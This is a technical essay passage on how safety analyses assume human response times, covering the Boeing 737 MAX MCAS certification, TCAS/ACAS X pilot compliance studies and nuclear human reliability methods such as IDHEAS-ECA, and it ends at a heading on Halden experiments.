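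Collecting such data is hardly practical. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one crew in 10,000 is slow, a manufacturer would have to surprise about 30,000 crews and see no slow responses. Making the fault rarer would make the assumption about the crew easier to test. If better equipment reduced the fault rate to one in 10 million hours, one slow crew in 100 would be acceptable, and testing about 300 crews would be enough.

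For the wind-up turns, Boeing sought to meet the "hazardous" limit of one in 10 million by multiplying the chance of the fault by one in 1,000, the chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its flight range. The fault itself could then occur once in 10,000 hours. The reviewers objected that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests. Even if that figure is valid here, pilots could respond slowly in only one case in 100 if catastrophes are to stay below one in a billion. At that rate, the chance that at least one of two pilots would be slow is about 2%. Two pilots are far too few to estimate the rate, but one slow response between them was a good reason to test more.

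### The case for counting on trained pilots

A safety analysis has to rely on the crew to some extent. Pilots practise for failures, and without relying on them, a designer would have to automate every correction, adding equipment that can also fail. MCAS was automation that created a new hazard. The Joint Authorities Technical Review acknowledges that the existing timing standards had served the industry well for decades, and gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over the previous five years.

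Boeing could also argue that the required action was familiar. It told the House committee that its experts had considered repeated activations caused by a faulty sensor and decided that crews could manage them with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". The previous Lion Air flight landed safely, which shows that this was possible. Aviation Week reports that Boeing's use of 4 seconds followed accepted FAA standards. A draft FAA review after the first crash found no breach of the certification rules.

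The safety record is good evidence that the system as a whole worked, but it averages over many kinds of failure, most of which may be rare, easy to recognise or harmless until the crew has had time to respond. The record is weak evidence of how crews respond to a new function that they have never seen fail. As the NTSB points out, the FAA's permission to assume a correct response also depended partly on the manufacturer showing that its controls and warnings were designed to minimise crew errors. But Boeing had not examined the combination of warnings that a faulty sensor would produce.

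The pilots were also not fully trained for this failure. Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew operating manual in early 2016, around the time it was extending the function to lower speeds. The crew that landed safely let several activations pass before using the cutout switches, so their landing is weak support for a 4-second response.

After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. The agency told Aviation Week that it had acted immediately on the information available. The directive addressed the gap in pilots' knowledge, but it still relied on crews to respond correctly and in time. The Ethiopian accident happened four months later.

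### The recommendations of 2019

In September 2019, the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations, A-19-10 to A-19-16 (NTSB, 2019). In the first three, which concern existing designs, the NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX taking into account every alert that could accompany a fault, to require the same of manufacturers of other US-certified airliners, and to notify foreign regulators. The NTSB said manufacturers should change the design, the procedures or the training where pilots might not act as assumed.

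In two more recommendations, the NTSB asked for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots and for regulations requiring manufacturers to use them. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had concluded that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular system design. The NTSB thought it likely that better methods had since become available, but found that certification did not require them. The last two recommendations call for cockpit systems that tell the crew which action is most urgent when many alerts occur together. In the letter, the NTSB asked the FAA to reply within 90 days, so the letter does not show what the FAA later changed.

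The NTSB did not propose a new number to replace the 4 seconds. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA base its recognition and reaction times on scientific studies that include the effect of surprise, and that manufacturers justify a response time for each failure, taking into account all the alerts it triggers. They also recommended that test pilots wait that long before starting to recover. This would be a clear improvement, although each failure would still have a single fixed response time.

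They also recommended tests in which pilots depart from the manufacturer's assumptions, for example by leaving the aircraft out of trim after a failure. Such a test needs no estimate of response time because it measures what the aircraft does without the response. Indonesian investigators ran one for MCAS after the Lion Air crash. According to the House committee, they found that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

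## Mid-air collision avoidance: from a standard pilot to a probabilistic one

Pilots also have only seconds to respond when two aircraft are about to collide, and analysts of these encounters have gone much further in replacing the fixed response time. All large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. Radars have recorded hundreds of thousands of these instructions, so researchers can check their assumptions about pilots against real behaviour. Boeing could not do this for MCAS because the function was new.

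### How TCAS works and the pilot it was designed for

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate their distance, direction and altitude, and the time until the two aircraft are closest. It can issue two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory helps the crew look for the other aircraft and prepare for a possible manoeuvre, but pilots must not manoeuvre in response to it. A resolution advisory gives a vertical manoeuvre, such as a climb or descent at 1,500 feet a minute. Its threshold for the time to closest approach ranges from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems coordinate their resolution advisories so that the aircraft don't both climb or both descend. International procedures require pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with an air traffic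 controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

Engineers usually test such systems with a standard pilot defined by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), who follows every advisory. After a first advisory, this pilot waits 5 seconds and then accelerates up or down at 0.25 g. After a later advisory, the delay is 2.5 seconds, and the acceleration rises to 0.35 g if the advisory reverses direction or requires a faster climb or descent. TCAS selects and times its advisories on the same assumptions.

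Simple arithmetic shows what a delay costs. A climb of 1,500 feet a minute is 25 feet a second, and at 0.25 g (about 8 feet per second squared) an aircraft in level flight takes about 3 seconds to reach it. If the pilot waits d seconds, then t seconds after the advisory the aircraft has climbed about

height gained = 25 × (t − d) − 39 feet

once it has reached the full rate. The 39 feet are the height lost while it accelerates. After 25 seconds, the standard pilot has gained about 460 feet and a pilot who waited 10 seconds about 335. Analysts count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so both pilots would probably escape one. A pilot who never responds gains nothing.

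The standard delay is realistic on average. Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, cites an analysis of 79 advisories recorded on board aircraft of four European airlines between 2002 and 2004. The mean delay was close to 5 seconds for first advisories and slightly over the standard for later ones, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. Most pilots accelerated less than the standard pilot does. TCAS gives the pilot the required action, so the pilot has much less to diagnose and decide, which probably helps explain why the standard delay is more realistic than Boeing's 4 seconds was. But researchers can measure a delay only when the pilot responds, so these figures don't show how many pilots never respond.

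### How often pilots comply

In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2018) measured that share using US radar data from 2008 to 2016. Their sample contained 80,955 encounters in which the first advisory was a plain "climb" or "descend". They excluded military and formation flights, very short encounters, and encounters in which the advisory later changed direction.

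A pilot counted as compliant if the aircraft was climbing or descending in the advised direction at 400 feet a minute or more within 15 seconds. This is a lenient test, since the advisory calls for 1,500 feet a minute. The radars recorded positions only about every 4.6 seconds and rounded altitudes to 25 or 100 feet, so the data were too coarse to measure delay or acceleration.

By this definition, pilots complied with 56% of advisories. Londner and Moss then used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend statistically on which others, to find which features of an encounter best predict compliance. Five features predicted it directly in the network they chose, and the table lists them in order of influence.

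| Feature of the encounter | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Whether the advisory opposes the aircraft's current climb or descent | 29% if it does, about 71% if not |
| Whether the aircraft are approaching parallel runways | 45% if they are, 62% if not |
| Whether the advisory is to climb or descend | 44% for climb, 77% for descend |
| Horizontal distance between the aircraft | Lower when they are close: for example 39% under 1 nautical mile, 57% at 1–2 and 70% at 2–3 |
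| The aircraft's current vertical speed | Weak relationship |

The example for distance covers only climb advisories to aircraft in nearly level flight, away from parallel approaches. Compliance also varies with combinations of features. Only 7% of pilots complied when an advisory opposed their current flight path during a parallel approach.

Londner and Moss turned these results into a lookup table that gives a response probability for each combination of the five features. The table lets the response depend on the situation, but it covers only whether pilots respond, not how fast. Its predictions had a typical error of 0.39, compared with about 0.50 for predicting 56% in every encounter. This comparison somewhat overstates the table's advantage, because they tested it on the same encounters they used to build it.

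The definition of compliance also distorts some results. Aircraft that were descending towards parallel runways at 500 to 1,000 feet a minute and received a "descend" advisory had a compliance rate of 99.98%. They were already descending faster than 400 feet a minute, so a pilot who did nothing would count as compliant. These cases make up 5% of the data. Londner and Moss suspect their definition may explain the relationship with vertical speed.

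Other studies with different definitions give very different rates, as the table shows. The European study and the survey are cited by Stroeve.

| Data | What counts as not responding | Share of advisories |
|---|---|---|
| US radar, 80,955 encounters | Not reaching 400 feet a minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds | 44%, or 38% without parallel approaches |
| European radar, 1,176 advisories | No response, or a response in the opposite direction, after 8 seconds | 10% of first advisories, 27% if they were to climb or descend |
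| Survey of 3,800 pilots | Pilots' own accounts | About 11% |

The European researchers also found that in 31% of cases pilots responded weakly, in the right direction but too slowly or too gently. An analyst's choice to count these as responses or not can change the estimated probability that a pilot responds as much as any real difference between pilots.

### Why pilots ignore advisories

Many advisories concern aircraft that are in no danger. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of US radar data in which 51% of advisories occurred while the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, the normal spacing between an aircraft flying by visual rules and one flying by instrument rules. Another 12% occurred during approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft routinely fly close together and the pilots can often see each other. Following a "climb" advisory there means abandoning the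 landing, which disrupts other traffic. When pilots didn't comply during parallel approaches, the advisory was to climb in 92% of cases.

US guidance allows pilots to disregard an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep safely clear. In the survey, 45% of the pilots who explained why they had not followed an advisory said they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. Another 15% said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 11% said they were too close to the ground.

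The radar data don't record whether a pilot had seen the other aircraft, so a justified decision looks the same as a missed warning, and the data can't show how many pilots made a mistake. Not following an advisory can be dangerous. According to Stroeve, it contributed to the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany.

### Why an average response probability can understate the risk

The risk depends on whether pilots respond to advisories in the encounters where a response would prevent a collision. A low overall compliance rate would hardly matter if pilots disregarded only the advisories that were safe to ignore.

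Londner and Moss simulated nearly 4 million encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic. Many of these would end in a near mid-air collision without TCAS, so they weighted each encounter by how likely it is in real traffic. They considered only encounters that began with a climb or descend advisory, which made up about 20% of the weighted total but 88% of the collision risk. Every pilot who responded did so exactly like the standard pilot.

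The simulations compared two ways to set the probability that a pilot would respond. One gave every pilot a probability of 66%, and the other took each pilot's probability from the lookup table, with the same average. This average was higher than the 56% in the radar data because the simulated traffic had a different mix of encounters and included no parallel approaches.

They measured safety with the risk ratio:

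risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with TCAS) / P(near mid-air collision without TCAS)

A lower ratio means that TCAS prevents more near collisions. With the situation-specific probabilities, the ratio was 21% higher when both aircraft had TCAS and 11% higher when only one did. The average response probability was the same, so the difference came from which encounters pilots responded in.

Let R be the probability of a response in a given encounter, and B the benefit of responding, meaning how much a response reduces the probability of a near mid-air collision. The expected reduction in that encounter is R × B. The covariance of R and B measures whether they tend to rise together:

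cov(R, B) = mean[(R − mean R) × (B − mean B)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives mean(R × B) − mean(R) × mean(B), so

mean(R × B) = mean(R) × mean(B) + cov(R, B)

An analyst who uses the average response probability keeps the first term and drops the covariance. This overestimates the benefit if pilots respond less often in encounters where a response matters more, because the covariance is then negative, and underestimates it if they respond more often in those encounters.

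Suppose there are two equally common types of encounter, with these invented values:

| Encounter type | Response probability | Benefit of responding | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low danger | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| High danger | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.205 |

The averages predict a reduction of 0.65 × 0.45 = 0.2925, or about 0.29, but the true reduction is 0.205. The covariance accounts for the difference:

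cov(R, B) = [(0.25 × −0.35) + (−0.25 × 0.35)] / 2 = −0.0875

If a response always prevents the near collision, the average risk without TCAS in this example is 0.45. The averages then give a risk ratio of 0.35, but the true ratio is 0.54.

In the simulations, response probability tended to fall as the benefit rose, which is why using the average response probability understated the risk. Londner and Moss do not explain why the effect was larger with two TCAS aircraft. One possible reason is that when one pilot is less likely to respond, so is the other. In the example, the chance that neither of two pilots responds is 0.1² in one type of encounter and 0.6² in the other, which averages 0.185. Using the average response probability of 0.65 for both pilots gives 0.35², or about 0.12.

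The formula holds for any data, but the 21% and 11% are much less certain. The simulated encounters with the largest benefits typically involved two aircraft flying level and head-on, where a response was essential. The radar encounters used for the same rows of the lookup table were more varied, and some occurred during procedures where the pilots could probably see each other and safely ignore the advisory. Londner and Moss acknowledge that the low response probability in the most dangerous simulated encounters partly reflects this mismatch. Real pilots about to collide might respond more often.

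The radars were also mainly near large airports and recorded few encounters that would have ended in a near collision without TCAS. Some rows of the table had no radar data, so Londner and Moss gave them a default probability of 0.5. Some of the rows with little or no data applied to a significant number of the dangerous simulated encounters.

### Varying delay, response and sensor errors together

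Every pilot who responded in these simulations still took exactly 5 seconds. Analysts can also vary the delay by using Monte Carlo simulation, running a model many times with values drawn at random. *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for this called CAVEAT, developed with the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. It draws each pilot's delay and acceleration from lognormal distributions and adds random errors to the altitude, distance and direction measurements.

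In one example, two aircraft in level flight are on course to collide. Without random variation, TCAS separates them by 900 feet. Stroeve and colleagues then ran the encounter 10,000 times with sensor errors and varying pilot delays. The average separation was 867 feet, and no run ended in a near mid-air collision. When they also gave each pilot only an 80% chance of responding to each advisory, the average separation rose to 963 feet, but 0.58% of runs ended in a near mid-air collision. An analyst who looked only at the average would conclude that the encounter had become safer.

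Stroeve's 2023 study used CAVEAT to compare several pilot models over a million runs for each type of encounter. Without an advisory, every encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision. In the models with random delays, pilots responded to a first advisory after a fixed 2.5 seconds plus a lognormal time with a mean of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About 95% of pilots who respond therefore do so within 8 seconds. The table shows how many near mid-air collisions remained per 10,000 encounters when both aircraft had TCAS.

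| Pilot behaviour | Straight flight | Turns and changes in climb or descent |
|---|---|---|
| Both respond like the standard pilot | 0.01 | 39 |
| Both always respond, with random delay and acceleration | 0.2 | 46 |
| Each has a 90% chance of responding at first, and may reconsider at later advisories | 12 | 76 |
| Each has a 90% chance of responding, and keeps to the first decision | 111 | 195 |
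| One responds like the standard pilot, the other never responds | 48 | 333 |

Random delays had little effect compared with missing responses. In straight flight, pilots who stuck to a decision to ignore the first advisory had about nine times as many near collisions as pilots who could reconsider. A later advisory gives the crew another chance to respond.

The conventional method for testing collision avoidance systems leaves out the most important case. Analysts simulate encounters in which both pilots respond and encounters in which one does not, and then combine the results:

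P(near collision) = R × P(both respond) + (1 − R) × P(one does not)

Here R is the response probability, and the other two terms on the right are the chances of a near collision in the two sets of simulations. For straight flight with R = 0.9, this gives about 5 near collisions per 10,000 encounters. But if each pilot independently ignores 10% of advisories, exactly one pilot ignores them in 18% of encounters and both do in 1%. In that 1%, nothing prevents the near collision, so the total is

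0.81 × 0.000001 + 0.18 × 0.00478 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0109

or about 109 per 10,000, close to the simulated 111. The case that the conventional method omits accounts for 100 of them.

This result depends heavily on the 10% non-response rate, which Stroeve chose because it resembles the European and survey figures. If pilots ignored 38% of advisories, as in the US data without parallel approaches, both pilots would ignore them in about 14% of encounters. That calculation assumes the two pilots decide independently and ignore advisories as often in dangerous encounters as in harmless ones, and the data support neither assumption. Stroeve also notes that there is little evidence on how often pilots respond to later advisories. The model leaves out pilots who manoeuvre in the wrong direction, although the European radar study counted such responses.

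Sensor errors usually contributed less to the risk than pilots did, but they could greatly change the outcome of an individual encounter. In one encounter where only one pilot responded, TCAS issued a climb advisory in one run and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart. In another run, slightly different measurements led TCAS to advise that pilot to keep descending, and the aircraft passed within 53 feet of each other vertically.

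### Building uncertain pilots into the system

Analysts can use a pilot model to test a finished system, and designers can use one to choose which advisories the system gives. Designers developed the ACAS X family of systems this way, including ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS on airliners. TCAS uses fixed rules, whereas ACAS Xa looks up the value of each possible advisory in tables computed in advance.

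The designers start with a probabilistic model of how pilots respond and aircraft move, and a reward function that assigns costs to near collisions and to unnecessary or disruptive advisories. They then use dynamic programming, which computes the best choice now from the best choices available later. In simplified form, the value of issuing advisory a in situation s is

value(s, a) = reward(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × best value(s′)

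The sum runs over every situation s′ that could follow. P(s′ | s, a) includes the uncertainty about the pilot, because the pilot may ignore an advisory and leave the aircraft on its old path.

The invented example below shows why this could change an advisory. It uses Londner and Moss's compliance rates outside parallel approaches and assumes a 50% chance of a near collision if the pilot does nothing.

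| Advisory | Risk if followed | Response probability | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 2% | 58% | 22% |
| Descend | 5% | 69% | 19% |

Under the standard pilot assumption, a designer would choose "climb". With realistic response probabilities, "descend" is safer because more pilots follow it. Londner and Moss make the same argument, although neither they nor Stroeve shows that ACAS Xa distinguishes between climb and descend advisories in this way. The published ACAS Xa standard does not describe the decision model or reward function behind the tables, so readers cannot tell from it what response probabilities the designers used.

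ACAS Xa did well in conventional tests. Stroeve cites a European study that found a safety benefit over TCAS of 16 to 24% when pilots follow the advisories and 47% when one pilot doesn't, with about 60% fewer advisories. The Monte Carlo results were more mixed. In encounters with both turns and changes in climb or descent, ACAS Xa had 34 near collisions per 10,000 with standard pilots, and TCAS had 39. When delays and accelerations varied, ACAS Xa had 49 and TCAS had 46. In encounters with turns only, the same variation increased near collisions about sixfold for ACAS Xa and by 13% for TCAS, but ACAS Xa still had far fewer (3 per 10,000, compared with 23).

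These comparisons cannot show which system is safer, because Stroeve used a development version of ACAS Xa and artificial encounters in which the aircraft came closest at an altitude of about 12,000 feet. They do show that a system designed for uncertainty in pilots' responses can still be sensitive to how those responses vary. Stroeve argues in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that repeated tuning can fit a design to the assumptions of the simulations used to test it. Authorities therefore need independent models when they decide whether to approve a design.

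In the 2023 study, whether the pilot responded also made a much larger difference than which of the two systems the aircraft used. Better training may therefore reduce the risk more than better advisory logic. Some Airbus aircraft avoid the problem of pilots not responding by having the autopilot carry out the advisory.

### Remote pilots

Remote pilots of unmanned aircraft have a harder task. They may use ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X that issues horizontal as well as vertical advisories. It also provides earlier guidance, starting a few minutes before the closest approach, on which turns, climbs and descents to avoid. The pilot has to interpret this guidance, choose a manoeuvre and usually ask air traffic control for permission.

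*Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean) cites experiments with an early version of the system. Remote pilots took an average of 17 seconds to respond to the early guidance, including time to coordinate with controllers, but about 2.8 seconds to respond to a resolution advisory. Individual responses to advisories ranged from under 1 second to more than 10. Pilots followed 94% of vertical advisories and 94% of first horizontal advisories, but less than 50% of horizontal advisories from the fourth update onwards. The experimenters attributed this drop to the large number of updates.

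Earlier models of remote pilots covered only parts of this task. One drew separate random delays for the initial response, coordination with controllers and carrying out the manoeuvre, but did not include resolution advisories. Another included both guidance and advisories, but used fixed delays. The CAVEAT model covers both and allows random delays, but an analyst must set 40 parameters when all its random elements are active. It draws a pilot's delays once per run, so a slow pilot stays slow throughout.

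Stroeve and colleagues simulated 36 encounters between two unmanned aircraft to see how much the pilot's response delay matters. They fixed the delay at 4.5 seconds for most responses and 14.5 seconds when the pilot also consulted a controller. When pilots followed the early guidance both vertically and horizontally, none of the encounters with the short delay led to a resolution advisory, compared with 8% of those with the long delay.

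Yet a faster response did not always help. In one encounter, the aircraft passed each other when both pilots responded slowly. With the shorter delay, each aircraft kept turning and changing height in response to the other until the simulation ended. Small random sensor errors broke this deadlock in only three of ten runs. Stroeve and colleagues point out that controllers or more flexible pilots might resolve it in practice, and that an autopilot that strictly followed the guidance could produce the same deadlock.

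## Nuclear control rooms: calculating the chance that operators act too late

A nuclear plant's risk assessment requires a failure probability for each human action that safety depends on, just as it does for each pump and valve. Radars can record how thousands of pilots respond to collision advisories, but reactor operators rarely face a serious accident, so engineers have to estimate operators' response times from simulators, exercises and expert judgement.

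### Waiting rules and response curves

The simplest approach, used by designers in several countries, is to assume that operators do nothing useful for a set period after an accident begins, often 10 to 30 minutes. Automatic systems must keep the reactor safe until then. This is also a fixed response time, but it is long enough to be cautious for most actions. It doesn't give the probability that the crew succeeds after that period.

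In 1983, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published a handbook for the NRC on the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It includes a curve for the chance that a control room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event. The chance is 1 in 10 after 10 minutes, 1 in 100 after 20 and 1 in 1,000 after 30. Analysts could choose a higher curve for harder events or a lower one for easier events, but all the curves came largely from expert judgement.

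The Human Cognitive Reliability model (HCR), which followed in 1984, measures time in multiples of the crew's median response time. It has separate curves for the chance of no response when the crew is using routine skills, following rules, or solving a problem without rules. In the storage tank example, the operator has twice the median time, so this chance would be about 2%, 12% or 19%, respectively. Later simulator experiments did not support a clear division into these three types, and analysts began to fit lognormal curves to the crews' recorded times instead.

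### How the current US method counts errors

A curve of this kind gives the chance that a crew acts too late, but not the chance that it acts in time and does the wrong thing. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* separates Pc, the probability of a cognitive error when there is enough time, from Pt, the probability that time runs out.

To calculate Pc, an analyst first describes the accident and defines the human failure event, the failure of one required action, such as starting emergency cooling before the reactor core overheats. The analyst then lists the critical tasks, all of which must succeed, and decides which of five cognitive failure modes could affect each one: failure to detect, understand, decide, execute, or coordinate between teams. Each failure mode assumes that the earlier stages went well, so a failure to decide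 means the crew understood the situation but made the wrong choice.

Next, the analyst considers 20 performance-influencing factors, conditions that can make errors more likely. Three of them set a base probability for each failure mode: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. If none of the three causes difficulty, the base probability is 1 in 10,000 for detection and execution and 1 in 1,000 for the other failure modes. The NRC assumes that even a crew with supervision and peer checking can't do better than this.

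The other 17 factors, such as noise, fatigue and poor training, have weights that increase the base:

P(failure mode) = base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / Re

A factor with a weight of 3 triples the base. The increases are added together, so two factors with weights of 3 and 2 multiply the base by 4, not 6. Re is a recovery factor, which an analyst can set above 1 if the crew would have a specific opportunity to notice the error and correct it in time. The NRC warns against using this factor too freely, because the base probabilities already rest on data from people who checked their own work or had a colleague check it.

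Pc is then the chance that at least one failure mode occurs in at least one critical task:

Pc = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the individual failure modes.

### When both times are uncertain

Pt is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. In the earlier tank example, the time available was fixed at 120 seconds, and about 12% of responses came too late. But the time available also varies, since the tank may be fuller than usual when the alarm sounds, or the inlet flow may be stronger. The general formula is

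Pt = P(time required > time available) = ∫ P(time required > t) × f(t) dt

where f(t) is the probability density of the time available. For each possible time available, the formula takes the chance that the operator needs longer and weights it by how likely that time is.

If both times are lognormal and independent, the calculation is short. Suppose that the tank operator needs a median of 60 seconds, with a log standard deviation of 0.6, and has a median of 120 seconds, with a log standard deviation of 0.4. Then

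Pt = 1 − Φ(ln(120 / 60) / √(0.6² + 0.4²)) = 1 − Φ(0.693 / 0.721) = 1 − Φ(0.961) ≈ 0.17

The chance of a late response has risen from 12% to 17%, although neither median has changed. If the operator also has a 1% chance of a cognitive error, the total human error probability is

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.83 ≈ 0.18

Even training that removed every cognitive error would leave the operator failing about 17% of the time.

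The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. In an example from the NRC, a crew needs a median of 20 minutes and finishes within 24 minutes in 95% of cases. The median time available is 30 minutes, and the 95th percentile is 35 minutes. The table shows Pt for several assumptions about the time available.

| Time available | Pt |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.00013 |
| Lognormal | 0.0029 |
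| Gamma | 0.0029 |
| Normal | 0.0059 |
| Weibull | 0.025 |

Replacing the fixed value for the time available with a lognormal distribution makes failure about 22 times more likely. Switching from the lognormal to the Weibull distribution makes it nearly nine times more likely again, because more of the Weibull's probability lies at short times. The NRC says there is too little evidence to recommend any particular distribution, and suggests starting with the lognormal and then trying the others.

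It also states that using a fixed time available always underestimates Pt. That is true if the fixed value is the median and the crew usually has time to spare, as in both examples. If the typical crew were too slow, uncertainty in the time available would lower Pt, because the crew would sometimes have longer than expected. A fixed value can also make Pt too high if the analyst deliberately chose a short one.

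### Escaping a gas release in 60 seconds

In *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions*, Franklin, Grasso and Levine (2022) applied the method to workers at a hypothetical uranium fuel facility. The case is useful because the worker has so little time, although the setting is not a control room. In the confined-space scenario, uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive and radioactive compound, leaks into a small room and forms a white cloud. A lone worker stands one metre from the leak and three metres from the door, which opens about two seconds after the worker presses a button. The worker must get out within 60 seconds of the leak starting.

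The table shows how the analysts calculated the probability of each failure mode. Coordination does not apply, because the worker is alone.

| Failure mode | Base | Weights | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the leak | 0.001 | No colleague to check (10), distraction (1.2) | 0.0102 |
| Understand the danger | 0.01 | No colleague to check (1.1), distraction (1.1) | 0.012 |
| Decide to leave | 0.149 | No colleague to check (1.1), time pressure (1.1) | 0.178 |
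| Get out | 0.0001 | Time pressure (3) | 0.0003 |

Together these give a Pc of 0.197, most of which comes from one judgement about the decision to leave. The facility trains workers to stop work and leave immediately, but abandoning some routine tasks halfway could make the facility unsafe. Franklin and colleagues treated this as a conflict between goals, for which the method assigns an error probability of 0.14. In effect, they assumed that about one worker in seven would stay to finish the task. Without the conflict, Pc would be 0.034.

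For Pt, the analysts estimated that the escape would take between 10 and 52 seconds. They used a normal distribution with a mean of 31 seconds and a standard deviation of 10.5, which gives

Pt = 1 − Φ((60 − 31) / 10.5) ≈ 0.0029

P = 1 − (1 − 0.197)(1 − 0.0029) ≈ 0.199

So the worker fails to escape in time in about one case in five, nearly always because of a cognitive error.

The value of Pt is probably too low, even if the estimated times are right. Franklin and colleagues treated 10 and 52 seconds as roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles and divided the range by 4 to get the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, those percentiles are about 3.3 standard deviations apart, and dividing by 3.3 raises Pt to 0.012. The NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, and one with the same two percentiles gives 0.027, nine times the published value. The total would then be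 22%, a small change here because Pc is so large.

The split between error and lateness is also unclear here. A worker who stays to finish a task makes the wrong decision, but fails because the task takes too long. The analysts counted that delay in Pc, but counted the 2 to 15 seconds they allowed for deciding in Pt. If a worker hesitates for 20 seconds and then runs, the delay could count toward either.

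### Emergency cooling and the slowest crews

In a control room, the spread of response times can matter more than the typical time. In *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application*, Hunter, Pan and colleagues studied an emergency action called feed and bleed. Steam generators normally carry heat away from a pressurised-water reactor. If they lose their water supply, operators can pump cold water directly into the reactor and open relief valves to let hot coolant out. The NRC's standard plant models use a failure probability of 0.02 for this action at every such plant, in nearly all scenarios.

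In the base case, the plant has lost its outside electricity supply and all the pumps that feed the steam generators. The crew has clear instructions and regular training, so Pc is only about 0.004. It comes mainly from the chance that the crew misses a signal while attending to several alarms.

The time estimates came from the risk assessments of four plants. Each estimated time starts when the water in the steam generators falls to the level at which the procedure requires the crew to act.

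| Plant | Time required (minutes) | Time available (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 20 |
| B | 7–8 | 25 |
| C | 3 | 14.4 |
| D | 2 | 34 |

The estimates of the time required differ by a factor of four, although Hunter and colleagues expected the procedures to be nearly identical. After consulting NRC training staff, they set the median time required at 5 minutes and the time available at a fixed 20 minutes. They then had to decide how much slower than the median the slowest crews would be.

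If the 95th percentile is three times the median, 95% of crews finish within 15 minutes and Pt is 0.02. If it is twice the median, 95% finish within 10 minutes and Pt is 0.0005. Both times are under the 20-minute limit, but Pt is 40 times higher with the wider spread. The total failure probability is about 0.024 with the wider spread and 0.0045 with the narrower one. Hunter and colleagues preferred the narrower spread, based on their judgement and a preliminary analysis of simulator data.

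The base case leaves out the decision to start feed and bleed because the procedure requires it. Some analysts believe crews might still hesitate while they try to restore the normal water supply. Including that hesitation would raise Pc from 0.004 to 0.02, so analysts who disagree about one failure mode can produce estimates of Pc that differ by a factor of five.

Hunter and colleagues also considered a harder case, in which another source of water for the steam generators might still work, so a crew might put off feed and bleed in the hope of getting it running. They raised Pc to 0.04 and used the wider spread of response times. But they also judged the 20-minute limit too pessimistic and replaced it with a normal distribution around 30 minutes. This cut Pt from 0.02 to 0.004, because the longer average limit outweighed the added uncertainty about it.

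### Where the time estimates come from

Analysts usually calculate the time available from the physics of the plant. They may run a detailed computer model of heat and water flow, or divide the water in a tank by the rate at which pumps remove it. Repeating the calculation with different starting levels and pump combinations gives a range of times. Detailed models can take so long to set up and run that the NRC considers several runs practical only for the most important actions.

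Analysts estimate the time required from walk-throughs of the task, feasibility studies, recorded times from training exercises, and interviews with experienced operators, according to *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*. The NRC advises them to collect several independent estimates and to ask how long the fastest, average and slowest crews would take. They must also ask what share of crews would finish by each time, because they need to know which percentiles the ends of a range represent before they can turn it into a distribution.

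In the manual's portable generator example, half of all crews finish within 30 minutes and 95% within 40, which gives a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of about 0.17. The figure for control room actions is 0.28, and the NRC warns that times for work outside the control room could vary even more. The example is only an illustration, but an expert who gave the same estimates would probably be underestimating how long the slowest crews take.

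Structured expert elicitation is meant to reduce errors of this kind. NRC guidance calls for experts who represent the range of views in their field, have no conflicts of interest, and work from the same evidence. They form their own judgements, then explain and challenge them in a workshop before someone combines the results. The guidance also covers training in how to estimate probabilities and avoid common biases.

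The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory followed parts of this guidance when it reviewed how IDHEAS-ECA handles timing. Coles and colleagues describe a two-and-a-half-hour workshop with six experts, four from the NRC and two from industry. Two more industry experts replied by email. The laboratory asked how analysts should estimate the two times and what mistakes to avoid. It did not ask for response times, so the study offers advice on method but no new data on how long crews take. The project lacked the resources for independent review throughout the elicitation, which the guidance recommends.

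Even a full elicitation would only summarise what experts already believe. If none of them has seen a crew face a particular accident, their agreement on a number is weak evidence that the number is right.

### Comparing predictions with real crews at Halden

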